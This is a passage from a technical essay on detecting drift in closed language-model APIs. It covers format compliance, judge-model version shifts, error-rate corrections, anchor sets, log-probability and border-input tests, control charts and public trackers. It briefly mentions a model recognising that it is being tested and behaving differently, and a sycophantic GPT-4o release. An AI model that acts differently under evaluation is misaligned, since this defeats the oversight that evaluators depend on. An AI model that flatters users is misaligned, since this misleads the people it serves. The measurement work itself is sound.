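That drift deserves its own measurement. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* counts extraction failures as errors because they partly reflect how well a model follows instructions, while *EuroLLM-22B* argues that small differences in formatting should not affect tests of other abilities. An evaluator can satisfy both by splitting the score in two. If c is the share of replies in the requested format and a is the accuracy among them, the score of a harness that counts the rest as wrong is

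S = c × a

In the example, c fell from 98% to 88% while a stayed at 80%. The drop in c matters to a developer whose software reads the replies automatically, because the software now fails on about one reply in eight instead of one in fifty. For someone who reads the answers in a chat window, the model is as accurate as before. Each wave's report should therefore give the shares of unreadable, truncated, empty and refused replies for every format, next to the accuracy.

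## Checking whether the evaluator changed

The judge that grades open-ended replies is often a closed model too, and it can change for the same reasons as the model under test. If the judge becomes stricter between March and June, an unchanged model will seem to have got worse.

### How much judges differ between versions

Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had successive versions of commercial models review the same papers, which were awaiting decisions at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In a small sample, Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, rated 82% of papers on the accept side, while Opus 5.5, from September, rated 12% on that side. On 183 randomly drawn papers, the share fell by 52 points between these two versions, and on 60 papers it fell by 53 points between two versions of Gemini. When Guo repeated the reviews with the same version, at most 5 of about 24 papers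 switched between the accept and reject sides. Telling the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted widened the gap between the Opus versions from 68 to 79 points.

A newer judge can be more lenient or harsher than the one it replaces. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Scores rose by 45 points from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, then fell by 133 from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6. All 12 models' scores correlated about equally well with human scores (0.47 to 0.56), although their averages differed by up to 219 points. Someone who checks only the correlation can therefore miss a large shift. Partway through the study, the provider classed Sonnet 4 as a legacy model and its endpoint began refusing requests, so Sunkavalli could no longer use it as a judge.

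Editing the judge's instructions can have a similar effect. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) told a Gemini model to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower score when torn between two. The model's average scores for summaries fell by 0.10 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on which quality it was rating.

A change of judge can do more than raise or lower every score. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared neighboring versions of three open-weight judges on research proposals and found a different kind of change in each:

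| What changed | Example | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly the overall level | Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations | Adjust the average |
| The order of the items | Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones | Score the old replies again |
| The ability to tell items apart | Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score | Not use the new judge for this task |

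Mistral's written comments still discussed the particular faults of each proposal, so someone who read only the comments would not have noticed the problem.

### One violation rate, two reported rates

Suppose a model breaks a content rule in 10% of its replies in both March and June, and a judge checks 1,000 replies in each wave. A judge's sensitivity is the share of real violations it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable replies it passes. The March judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. By June the evaluator has a new judge, with 90% for both. The reported rates are

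March: 0.80 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 12.5%

June: 0.90 × 10% + 0.10 × 90% = 18%

The new judge catches more violations, but it also wrongly flags twice as many acceptable replies. The 5.5-point rise is 3.4 standard errors, so it would pass a significance test even though the model has not changed.

If θ is the true rate, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity, the reported rate is

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

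and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for judges in the same way. It recovers the true rate in both waves:

March: (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.075 / 0.75 = 10%

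June: (0.18 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.80 = 10%

The denominator, known as Youden's J, measures how well the judge distinguishes violations from acceptable replies. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags both at the same rate.

The evaluator has to estimate q₁ and q₀ by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include it in the standard error:

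SE = (1/J) √( p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ )

Here n is the number of replies the judge scored, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of violations and acceptable replies that people labeled. (Lee and colleagues also add a small adjustment for small samples, which the figures below leave out.) With 100 human labels of each kind, the 95% intervals are

| Wave | Reported rate | Corrected rate | Interval if q₁ and q₀ were exact | Interval with q₁ and q₀ estimated |
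|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 12.5% | 10% | 7.3% to 12.7% | 4.1% to 15.9% |
| June | 18% | 10% | 7.0% to 13.0% | 2.7% to 17.3% |

The margin of error on the difference between the waves grows from 4 points to 9 if each judge has its own labeled set. The correction removes the false rise, but the wider margin could easily hide a real one.

Most of the added uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, because 90% of the replies are acceptable. For the March judge, Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing up the labels gives about 3.5 acceptable replies for each violation. With the same 200 labels, this split lowers the standard error from 3.0 to 2.6 points.

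The evaluator could reduce the standard error still further, to 2.1 points, by having people label 200 random replies and counting the violations without a judge. Lee and colleagues likewise found that human labels alone did better than all seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough for the corrected judge to do better than human labels alone.

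Prediction-powered inference combines the human labels with the judge's. It starts from the human rate in the labeled sample, then adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's rate on all replies and its rate on the labeled ones. The fraction is smaller when the judge is worse. With the March judge and 200 random labels, the standard error is about 1.7 points.

Safety auditors may only need to know whether the violation rate is below some tolerance. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert the tolerance into the rate that the judge would report. For a tolerance of 15% and the June judge, that is

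0.90 × 15% + 0.10 × 85% = 22%

To certify the model at the 5% level, an auditor would need a reported rate below 19.8% if they knew the judge's error rates exactly, but below 17.2% if they estimated those rates from the 200 labels. The reported 18% meets only the first threshold, even though the true rate is well within the tolerance. Feng and colleagues call this loss of power the "Oracle Gap".

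### Scoring both waves with both judges

An evaluator who kept the raw replies can separate the judge from the model without estimating any error rates. In a crossed design, both judges score the replies from both waves. Suppose the judges are the same as before, but the true violation rate really did double, from 10% to 20%:

| | March judge | June judge |
|---|---|---|
| March replies | 12.5% | 18.0% |
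| June replies | 20.0% | 26.0% |

Without the crossed design, the evaluator would see only a rise of 13.5 points, from 12.5% to 26.0%. Across the rows, the new judge adds 5.5 points on the March replies and 6.0 on the June replies, an average judge effect of 5.75. Down the columns, the model effect is 7.5 points with the old judge and 8.0 with the new one, an average of 7.75. The two averages add up to the whole rise. They don't depend on whether the evaluator swaps the judge or the replies first, because they average over both orders.

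The interaction is the difference between the two judge effects, which is 0.5 points here. If it is large, the measured change in the model depends heavily on which judge is used, and the evaluator should report all four rates.

The design needs 2,000 more judge calls but no new replies from the tested model. Another 1,000 calls are worth making to have the March judge score the March replies again. If its new scores differ from its archived ones by more than its usual noise, the judge has changed despite keeping the same name.

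Guo's study includes a real crossed design with a large interaction. After removing the scores from the reviews that Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 had written of 22 papers, Guo had each version rate both sets of critiques with the paper in view. The writer of the critique corresponds to the tested model and the scorer to the judge. The published effects imply these shares on the accept side:

| | Scored by Opus 4.6 | Scored by Opus 5.5 |
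|---|---|---|
| Critiques by Opus 4.6 | 64% | 36% |
| Critiques by Opus 5.5 | 14% | 14% |

The newer judge, Opus 5.5, was 27 points harsher than the older judge on the older critiques, but neither harsher nor more lenient on the newer ones. The average judge effect of −14 points therefore doesn't describe either set. When the judges rated the same critiques without seeing the paper, Opus 5.5 was 17 points more lenient on average, so a judge effect measured with one prompt may not apply to another.

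A crossed design can't reveal a bias that both judges share, because that bias appears in all four cells. Adding a judge from another company helps. In a larger comparison without the papers, replacing the older critiques with the newer ones lowered the accept share by 35 points with the two Opus judges and by the same amount with GPT-6.1 Sol.

### When the old judge is gone

If the March judge is no longer available, the evaluator can still compare the two waves by having the June judge score both, provided the March replies were archived. Rescoring doesn't connect the new scores to a published series, and it doesn't help if the June judge changes next month.

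Both purposes require an anchor set, a fixed collection of replies with human labels that the current judge scores in every wave. Li points out that the tested model cannot affect these replies, so apart from chance, only a change in the judge can shift their scores. The anchors also supply the error rates needed for the Rogan–Gladen correction. For example, in a set of 100 violations and 100 acceptable replies, the March judge might flag 80 of the violations and 5 of the acceptable replies, and the June judge might flag 90 and 10.

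An evaluator who had no anchor set in March can partly make up for it by having people label a random sample of the March replies now and comparing their labels with the old judge's verdicts. The archive should contain both the replies and the verdicts.

The anchor set has to be large enough to detect the changes that matter. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 anchor essays gave at least an 86% chance of detecting four of the five version changes. The smallest change, 19 points out of 1,000, needed about 100. Adjusting with 100 anchors reduced the spurious 133-point decline between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 to 0.1 points on average, but any one set of 100 could leave an error of up to about 13 points.

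Using too few anchors can make a change in the judge look like a change in the tested model. Li simulated a judge that became harsher while the model stayed the same. With 200 anchors and frequent rescoring, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. With 50 anchors and a quarter as much rescoring, it attributed the change to the model in 48 of 60 runs.

Anchors should also resemble the replies in the test. Zhang and Yang found that GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on 48 anchors but by 0.73 on a larger pool of proposals. For Gemma, the shift was larger on the anchors (0.30) than on the pool (0.11). Anchors that are clearly good or bad may reveal little about borderline replies, where a change of judge often matters most.

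### Do a fixed judge's errors cancel?

Kaplan's argument, that the biases of an unchanged judge cancel between waves, suggests that much of this work is unnecessary if the judge stays the same. With constant error rates, the reported change is

p₂ − p₁ = J(θ₂ − θ₁)

The false alarms on acceptable replies do cancel, so an unchanged model shows no change on average. But the factor J remains and shrinks real changes. With the March judge, a rise in the true rate from 10% to 20% appears as only 7.5 points.

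The equation holds only if the judge makes the same errors on both waves' replies. Lee and colleagues state this assumption openly and name length and style as factors that could break it. Suppose the March judge scores both waves and the true rate stays at 10%, but an update makes the model's replies longer. The judge now wrongly flags 10% of acceptable replies instead of 5%, and the reported rate rises to

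0.80 × 10% + 0.10 × 90% = 17%

The reported rate is 4.5 points higher even though neither the judge nor the violation rate has changed. Correcting the reported rate with the March error rates gives (0.17 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75, or 16%, which increases the false rise to 6 points.

A change in the judge's blind spot causes the opposite error. Suppose the updated model also starts revealing personal data in 5% of replies that were previously acceptable, and the judge never flags this. The true rate rises to 15%, but the judge reports

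0.80 × 10% + 0.05 × 85% = 12.25%

which is slightly less than in March.

Kaplan acknowledges that a judge can have blind spots, and that no judge can help if the model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves differently. But Kaplan also treats the null test as direct evidence that the judge's biases cancel. The two samples in a null test have the same style, so the test can't show whether the biases still cancel when the style changes.

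Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a judge's errors can fail to cancel so badly that they reverse the ranking of two models. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro questions, which have known correct answers. On biology, Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but Mistral Large, one of the judges, rated it 12.7 points lower (95% interval, 7.9 to 17.3 points lower). Mistral Large's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Applying one Rogan–Gladen correction to both models increased the false deficit to 33 points.

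Gemma and Qwen come from different companies and probably differ more than most successive versions of one model. Comparing them is closer to comparing results before and after a provider puts a different model behind an alias. Guo's results suggest that wording also matters within one family. When Guo had the critiques rewritten to remove evaluative language but keep every technical point, the effect measured with GPT-6.1 Sol shrank from 35 points to 24 points.

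The remedy is to label a random sample of replies from each wave and estimate the judge's error rates separately for each wave. Anchors can't replace these labels because anchors are old replies in the old style. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, but a small difference is not enough to show that the errors cancel. On math, for example, the two models were practically tied, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero. Both judges still scored Gemma about 4 points lower, with intervals that excluded zero.

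Prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model, did better. With Mistral Large, it estimated that Gemma was 0.9 points behind on math, well within the margin of error. On biology, it got the direction right but estimated a lead of 14.9 points, three times the true lead. If J is close to zero, the evaluator needs a better judge or human grading.

Evaluators can at least keep an open-weight judge unchanged, because no provider can retire it or edit its instructions. Zhang and Yang identified each judge by a hash of its exact revision and published the random seeds, so others can run the same judge years later. The same judge may still label a few replies differently on a second pass, as Kaplan's scorer did.

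An open judge's error rate can vary with the task and the prompt even though its weights are fixed. Fiedler's other judge, the open-weight Gemma 4 31B, also got the direction wrong on biology. Mistral Small 3.2's collapse partly reversed when Zhang and Yang reworded the prompt, and it did not occur on code reviews. Evaluators should therefore test an open judge on their own task before committing to it. They can also use a strong closed judge for the main result and an open one as a check. If the closed judge's scores for the same archived replies change while the open judge's don't, the closed judge has probably changed.

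### Human standards shift too

All of these corrections treat human labels as the truth, but people's standards can also change. Sunkavalli lists drift among the long-documented effects in human essay grading. Someone who has read 300 replies may begin to flag kinds of violation they didn't think of when they wrote the rules. They may also get used to mild violations and start letting them pass.

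A shift in human labelers' standards looks like drift in the model if they label the March replies in March and the June replies in June, and like drift in the judge if they relabel the anchors every few months. Li acknowledges that the anchor method depends on the human standard staying valid, and suggests refreshing the anchors periodically to set a new baseline.

The evaluator can avoid much of the problem by having people label both waves in one period, in random order and with the dates hidden. Mixing in some replies that the same people labeled months earlier shows whether their standards have changed. Suppose they relabel 100 old replies and change 12 labels, 10 of them from acceptable to violation. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the labelers have probably become stricter. If the new standard is better,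 they should apply it to both waves.

How many people need to label each reply depends on the task. On four sets of English essays in Sunkavalli's study, the average scores of two trained raters differed by at most 1% of the scale. Conference reviewers agree much less. Across 36,464 ICLR submissions, Guo found a correlation of 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two. On a task like that, one person's label is too noisy to treat as the truth, and some of the judge's apparent errors will be that person's.

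## Continuous monitoring and dating a change

A full evaluation uses several prompt formats, repeated replies and human labels, which make it too expensive to run every day. An evaluator who runs one every two months may find that something changed between two waves but can't say when, which was Huang's difficulty with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A much cheaper test, run every hour, can let the evaluator date the change and run the full evaluation straight away. This test only has to react when the system changes, even if it measures nothing users care about.

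### Watching a single token

Some APIs can return, along with each token, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a test on these numbers:

1. Send the one-letter prompt "x" and ask for one token of output, with the log probabilities of the top tokens (5 to 20 of them, depending on the provider).
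2. Collect N such replies from each of the two periods.
3. Average each token's log probability within each period. If a token is missing from a reply's list, use the lowest value on that list, since the missing value can't be higher.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average over all n tokens:

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|

5. Shuffle the 2N replies into two random groups many times, recalculating S each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an S at least as large as the real one.

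Suppose three tokens had probabilities of 60%, 20% and 10% last week and 50%, 25% and 10% this week. Their log probabilities have changed by 0.18, 0.22 and 0, so S is about 0.13. An evaluator who saw only the chosen tokens would need about 380 replies from each week to have an 80% chance of noticing that the first token's probability had dropped from 60% to 50%. Log probabilities show the drop almost directly, though they fluctuate a little between identical requests, for the same reasons that replies vary at a temperature of 0. The shuffling shows how large an S those fluctuations can produce.

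To test the method, Chauvin and colleagues altered five small open models in 290 known ways, by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding noise to them. They compared log probabilities with Model Equality Testing, described below, and with accuracy on 100 algebra questions. The AUC in the table is the probability that a changed model gives a larger test statistic than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

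| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The costs are for sending each prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1's prices. Each test used ten replies per prompt from each period, so $0.14 pays for a fresh sample every ten hours.

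The intervals for log probabilities and algebra questions overlap, so the clearest advantage of log probabilities is their lower price. They also seem better at detecting very small changes. They reliably revealed the deletion of 0.1% of a model's weights, while the algebra questions were reliable only when about 6% were deleted, and Model Equality Testing only when half were. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that changes the weights far less.

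### Four months of hourly checks

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints, each a specific model served by a specific provider, every hour for more than four months in 2025. They flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 were on open-weight models, which users might have expected to be more stable because the weights are public. The other three included one on xAI's Grok 4 and one on GPT-4o served by Microsoft's Azure. They flagged none on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints.

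Nobody knows how many of the 37 detected changes were real. When the researchers asked about some of the earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Two of the 37 were repeats, in which the free and paid versions of a model changed together. In another, the tokens' text changed but their probabilities didn't, probably because of a superficial change in the tokenizer.

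The field rule was also much less sensitive than the laboratory test. Each hour, it compared the latest 24 replies with the 24 before them and reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of 2.7. These strict thresholds reduced false alarms, but the claim that the method can detect a single step of fine-tuning is based on the laboratory test and doesn't apply to these field results.

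OpenAI's record therefore rules out only large shifts. Its endpoints were observed for a combined 6.9 years. At the average rate for all providers, they would have changed about six times, so they were probably steadier than most. A true rate of up to 0.4 changes per endpoint per year would still fit the data. One of these endpoints was gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the pinned model name for which Ristea and Mavroudis collected 129 fingerprints the following spring. The two periods don't overlap, but the contrast suggests that a model can return many different fingerprints without a large change in its output.

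Comparing adjacent windows is a good way to date an abrupt change. S rises as new replies fill the later window, peaks 24 hours after the change, when the earlier window contains only old replies and the later one only new replies, and then falls. Hourly requests can also show when the service itself changed. Chauvin and colleagues could tell that between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on September 24, 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter. That rule would raise the yearly cost of the test from $0.14 to about $1.70.

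A bigger obstacle is that only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter (23%) returned log probabilities. Where the method works, it can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or show whether the behavior an evaluator cares about has changed. A provider could switch chips and shift every probability slightly without changing any answer that matters, or make the model stop earlier without affecting the first token.

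### Comparing whole replies

When an API returns only text, the evaluator can still test whether two sets of replies come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this by lining up pairs of replies to the same prompt and counting the positions at which they have the same token. If the system hasn't changed, an old reply should match a new one about as well as it matches another old one. The test statistic, known as the maximum mean discrepancy, is

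D = (average match among old replies) + (average match among new replies) − 2 × (average match between old and new)

Suppose that, on average, two old replies of 50 tokens match in 12 positions, two new ones also match in 12, and an old and a new one match in 9. Then D is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the system had not changed, D would be about zero. Again, shuffling the replies between the two groups shows how large D gets by chance.

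Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a fragment of a Wikipedia article in one of five languages. With ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models with weights stored at lower precision or watermarked output. It also detected light fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time, although the prompts were unrelated to code. Its much poorer results in the comparison with log probabilities are consistent with these findings, because many of the alterations in that comparison were far smaller.

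In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints that served four of Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 each. They found that 11 gave a different distribution of replies from the weights Meta had published. Replies from some endpoints differed more from those of the published weights than a different model's replies would have. Outsiders don't have the weights of a closed model, so they can only compare new replies with archived ones, which can reveal a change but not which version is correct. If they don't have the model's tokenizer, they also have to compare replies character by character, and the test was weaker when done that way.

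A result of "no difference" applies only to the prompts in the test. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the method on unofficial services that claim to resell well-known models. The method flagged one service's GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 as different from the official versions on mathematics and science questions. The paper warns that passing the test does not certify that a service is faithful to the original model.

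### Prompts on which the model is undecided

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, reduce the cost by looking for "border inputs", prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. With only two tokens in play, the temperature formula gives the one whose raw score is g higher a probability of

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−g / T))

At a tie, g is 0 and P is 50% at any temperature T. If a small change to the model raises g to 0.01, P becomes 50.25% at a temperature of 1, which is too small a change to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, P becomes 99.995%, so a prompt that used to produce two different answers now almost always produces the same one. A prompt with a clear favorite would produce the same answer before and after.

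Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and variation between identical requests make near-ties common. To find them, the researchers sent many single-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and kept those that produced more than one answer. They then collected 50 reference replies to each of five of these border inputs, and later checked for changes with three new replies to each.

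With so few replies, the absence of one of the two answers isn't enough to justify an alarm. If a prompt is still evenly tied, three replies will all be the same a quarter of the time, so at least one of the five prompts would raise a false alarm in 76% of checks. The method instead measures how far the shares of the answers have moved on each prompt (half the sum of the absolute differences) and averages this over the five prompts. On altered open models, it reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, run at a temperature of 0, reached 0.61 for the same money and needed $67 to reach 0.88. The $2.20 covers a complete check every hour, so the $0.14 price of log probabilities overstates their advantage. At ten requests an hour, log probabilities would cost $1.42.

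In the field, the researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. None of the 37 changes in the earlier study was confirmed as well as this one. The field rule probably missed some smaller changes, because it counted only average movements of more than 0.5 that lasted at least four days, and an evenly tied prompt that collapses to one of its old answers moves by exactly 0.5.

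These results provide little evidence about the most prominent closed models. A wider search found at least one border input for 78% of 131 endpoints, but it covered only endpoints costing no more than $0.50 per million tokens on average. Models that reason before answering are harder to test because the first token belongs to the reasoning, and the method failed on two endpoints that hid their reasoning. The method also needs a temperature near zero, which some newer models no longer let users set.

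### Control charts

A cheap test run every hour or day produces a long series of scores, and testing each one separately would produce many false alarms. It would also waste information, since five slightly low scores in a row are stronger evidence than one. A control chart called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the evidence. To watch for a fall, the evaluator calculates

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + (μ − xₜ)/σ − k)

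where xₜ is today's score, μ is the baseline average and σ is the standard deviation of daily scores when nothing has changed, which comes from null tests. The allowance k, usually 0.5, makes the sum drift back towards zero while the system is stable. The chart raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold h.

Suppose a model normally scores 80% with a standard deviation of 2 points, h is 4, and the true score falls by 3 points at the start of day 6:

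| Day | Score | Added to the sum | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | −1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 79% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 80% | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 82% | −1.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 78% | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 77% | +1.0 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 79% | 0 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 76% | +1.5 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 78% | +0.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 77% | +1.0 | 4.5 |

The alarm comes on day 10, although no single score was more than 2 standard deviations below the baseline. C was last at zero on day 4, so the chart's estimate for the start of the decline is day 5, one day before the actual start.

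*Practical Aspects of False Alarm Control for Change Point Detection* describes the general aim as the shortest possible delay for a given limit on false alarms. The usual measure of false alarms is the average time until the first one on an unchanged system. For daily scores with normally distributed noise and k = 0.5, the standard approximations give:

| Threshold h | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay, fall of 1σ | Average delay, fall of 2σ |
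|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 days | 6.4 days | 2.7 days |
| 4 | 340 days | 8.4 days | 3.3 days |
| 5 | 940 days | 10.4 days | 4.0 days |

Raising the threshold by 1 delays detection of a 1σ fall by two days on average, but almost triples the average time between false alarms. An average of one false alarm every 340 days still means about a 66% chance of at least one within a year.

These figures also assume that the evaluator knows the baseline exactly. A baseline averaged over ten days has a standard error of 0.32σ. If it is too high by that amount, a chart with h = 4 will raise a false alarm after about 55 days on average instead of 340. Collecting at least a month of baseline data is worthwhile when a test costs only cents.

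Whether an evaluator finds drift also depends on which periods they compare. *The Window Dilemma* (2026), a paper on detecting drift in data streams, argues that the drift a detector reports can result from how it divides the data into windows. Suppose a score falls by 0.1 points a day. Adjacent ten-day windows differ by only 1 point, which most detectors would not flag, but windows that start 60 days apart differ by 6. An evaluator should therefore compare new results with a fixed baseline to detect slow declines, and compare adjacent windows to detect sudden ones.

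After an alarm, the evaluator should repeat the cheap test with new replies and, if the change is still there, run the full evaluation at once. The changed version may be gone by the next scheduled wave, since OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic version of GPT-4o three days after releasing it. The evaluator also needs a full wave from before the alarm to compare against, which can't be collected afterwards. Scheduled waves are necessary even without an alarm, because the system can change in ways that a one-letter prompt doesn't reveal.

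### Public trackers

Several websites test popular models on a schedule and publish the results. Most rerun an ordinary benchmark, which is expensive. Chauvin and colleagues report that Daily-Bench tested five models four times a day for a total of $5 a day, and that its creator stopped after 40 days because of the cost. At that rate, a year would have cost $365 per model, close to the $332 for hourly algebra questions.

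Trackers that save money by asking fewer questions can detect only large changes. MarginLab runs 50 programming tasks a day through Claude Code. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the site counts a change as significant if it is at least about 13.8 points for a day's results, 4.8 for a week's 350 tasks or 2.3 for a month's 1,400. The daily threshold is consistent with comparing one score to an exactly known baseline. For a difference between two ordinary days to be significant, it would have to be almost 20 points. Only the weekly and monthly results are therefore worth reading, and they can't date a change to the day. *Did They Nerf Claude?* asks 50 science questions twice a day and has the same problem. Its operator also removed 27 runs from the history, six because they used a different number of questions and the rest because of usage limits or failed requests.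 Those reasons are sound, but if the rule for removing runs had been written in advance, readers could be sure that the scores didn't influence the decision.

A simple alarm rule can also mislead if it doesn't account for noise. Suppose a tracker reported a change whenever two consecutive results fell outside 90 to 110% of the expected score. If results varied by chance with a standard deviation of 5%, this would happen about 0.2% of the time even if the model hadn't changed. With a standard deviation of 10%, it would happen about 10% of the time. If the tracker also counted price and token use in its score, a price cut could move the score while the model's answers stayed the same. Keeping the tasks unpublished would make it harder for providers to tune their models to the test, but it would prevent others from repeating it.

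AI Stupid Level, the most elaborate of these sites, uses a method related to CUSUM. According to its *AI drift detection*, the site tests coding every four hours and reasoning and tool use every day. Each day, its detector measures how far the median falls below the running average, subtracts a tolerance of 0.01, and adds the result to a total. For coding and reasoning, it raises an alarm when the total reaches 0.30. On November 8, 2026, the site had 75 active detectors for 25 models, and none had raised an alarm.

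That is weaker evidence of stability than it seems. The constants make sense only for scores from 0 to 1, where 0.01 is one point out of 100. The running average also follows the score down, so the shortfall shrinks over time. With 50 days of history and no noise, a lasting fall of 5 points would trigger the alarm after about nine days, a fall of 3 points after about three weeks, and a fall of 2 points never. AI Stupid Level's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported no sustained decline on November 13, when that model's detectors had 50 to 52 days of history. The site has reason to be this cautious, because 75 charts with the strictest threshold in the table above would together produce a false alarm about every two weeks.

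To catch sudden collapses, AI Stupid Level also sends two simple tasks every hour and reacts when the score falls by at least 12 points. When the site replayed past data with an artificial fall from 100 to 50, it detected all 22 cases, typically within four hours. Its *Public Benchmark Methodology* (2026) gives no comparable figure for a 12-point fall. The site also records build identifiers where providers return them, but the methodology treats a new identifier only as a reason to investigate. The same caution applies to OpenAI's fingerprints.

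LiveNerf, a one-person project, follows good practice more closely than the others. Two and a half days after Claude Opus 5.5 launched, the project began by asking the model 2,336 questions four times each (NinjaHawk, 2026, *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*). The model got about 97% of them always right or always wrong. Most of the rest became a fixed panel of 78 questions. Like border inputs, these are the most likely to show a small change, because the model gets them right only some of the time. NinjaHawk set in advance the threshold for declaring a change and published the raw logs.

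Accuracy on the panel was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the ten after that. The smallest change the comparison could reliably detect was about 6.6 points, so these results don't establish a change in either direction. NinjaHawk also tested the panel on known changes:

| Known change | Accuracy (± standard error) | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Medium effort instead of high | −4.2 ± 3.9 points | −26% |
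| Low effort instead of high | −8.3 ± 4.5 points | −62% |
| Opus 5 instead of Opus 5.5 | −3.8 ± 6.3 points | −23% |

None of the accuracy changes met the project's 99% standard, so the panel could have missed the replacement of the whole model in a test of that size. Token counts changed much more clearly. In the daily runs, the median stayed between 588 and 606 tokens, which is better evidence against a quiet reduction in effort than the accuracy scores. Token counts take no extra work to collect, and an evaluator could plot them on a separate control chart.

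Choosing questions the model sometimes misses can also favor flawed questions. When NinjaHawk reviewed 80 of the selected questions, eight seemed to have wrong answer keys and about 30 were ambiguous. On a question with a wrong key, a better model can score lower. NinjaHawk left the panel unchanged to avoid altering the test halfway through, and published an analysis of how much these questions affect the results.

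### What user polls can show

On November 3, 2026, the technology site Android Authority published a reader poll on Google's Gemini. Walker (2026), in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*, reports that more than 60% of over 1,200 voters said Gemini had got worse in recent months. Just under 20% said it hadn't, 14.6% weren't sure, and 5.6% didn't use it.

The voters chose themselves, and the site ran the poll in response to complaints on Reddit, so people with a grievance had more reason to take part. The margin of error for a random sample of that size, about 3 points, therefore doesn't apply. Among voters who use Gemini, almost 65% said it was worse. The result would have been the same if only 30% of the site's Gemini users thought so but were a little over four times as likely to vote as the others. The poll also has no baseline, because nobody knows how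 many readers would say this about a product that hadn't changed. Running the same poll on several assistants at once would give a rough control.

On November 8, AI Stupid Level found none of the three Gemini models it tests below their recent baselines. The voters could still be right, because the tests use the API and many voters were judging an app or a phone assistant. A decline in the summer could also have become part of the baseline by November.

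Complaints are still worth following, because users try long conversations, unusual tasks and product features that no tracker covers. Users noticed both series of faults that Anthropic later confirmed. The timing of complaints is more informative than their number. A steady level may reflect rising expectations or fading novelty, but when complaints from unconnected users jump on a single day, an evaluator can check that date against the archived replies.

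## Deciding what caused a difference

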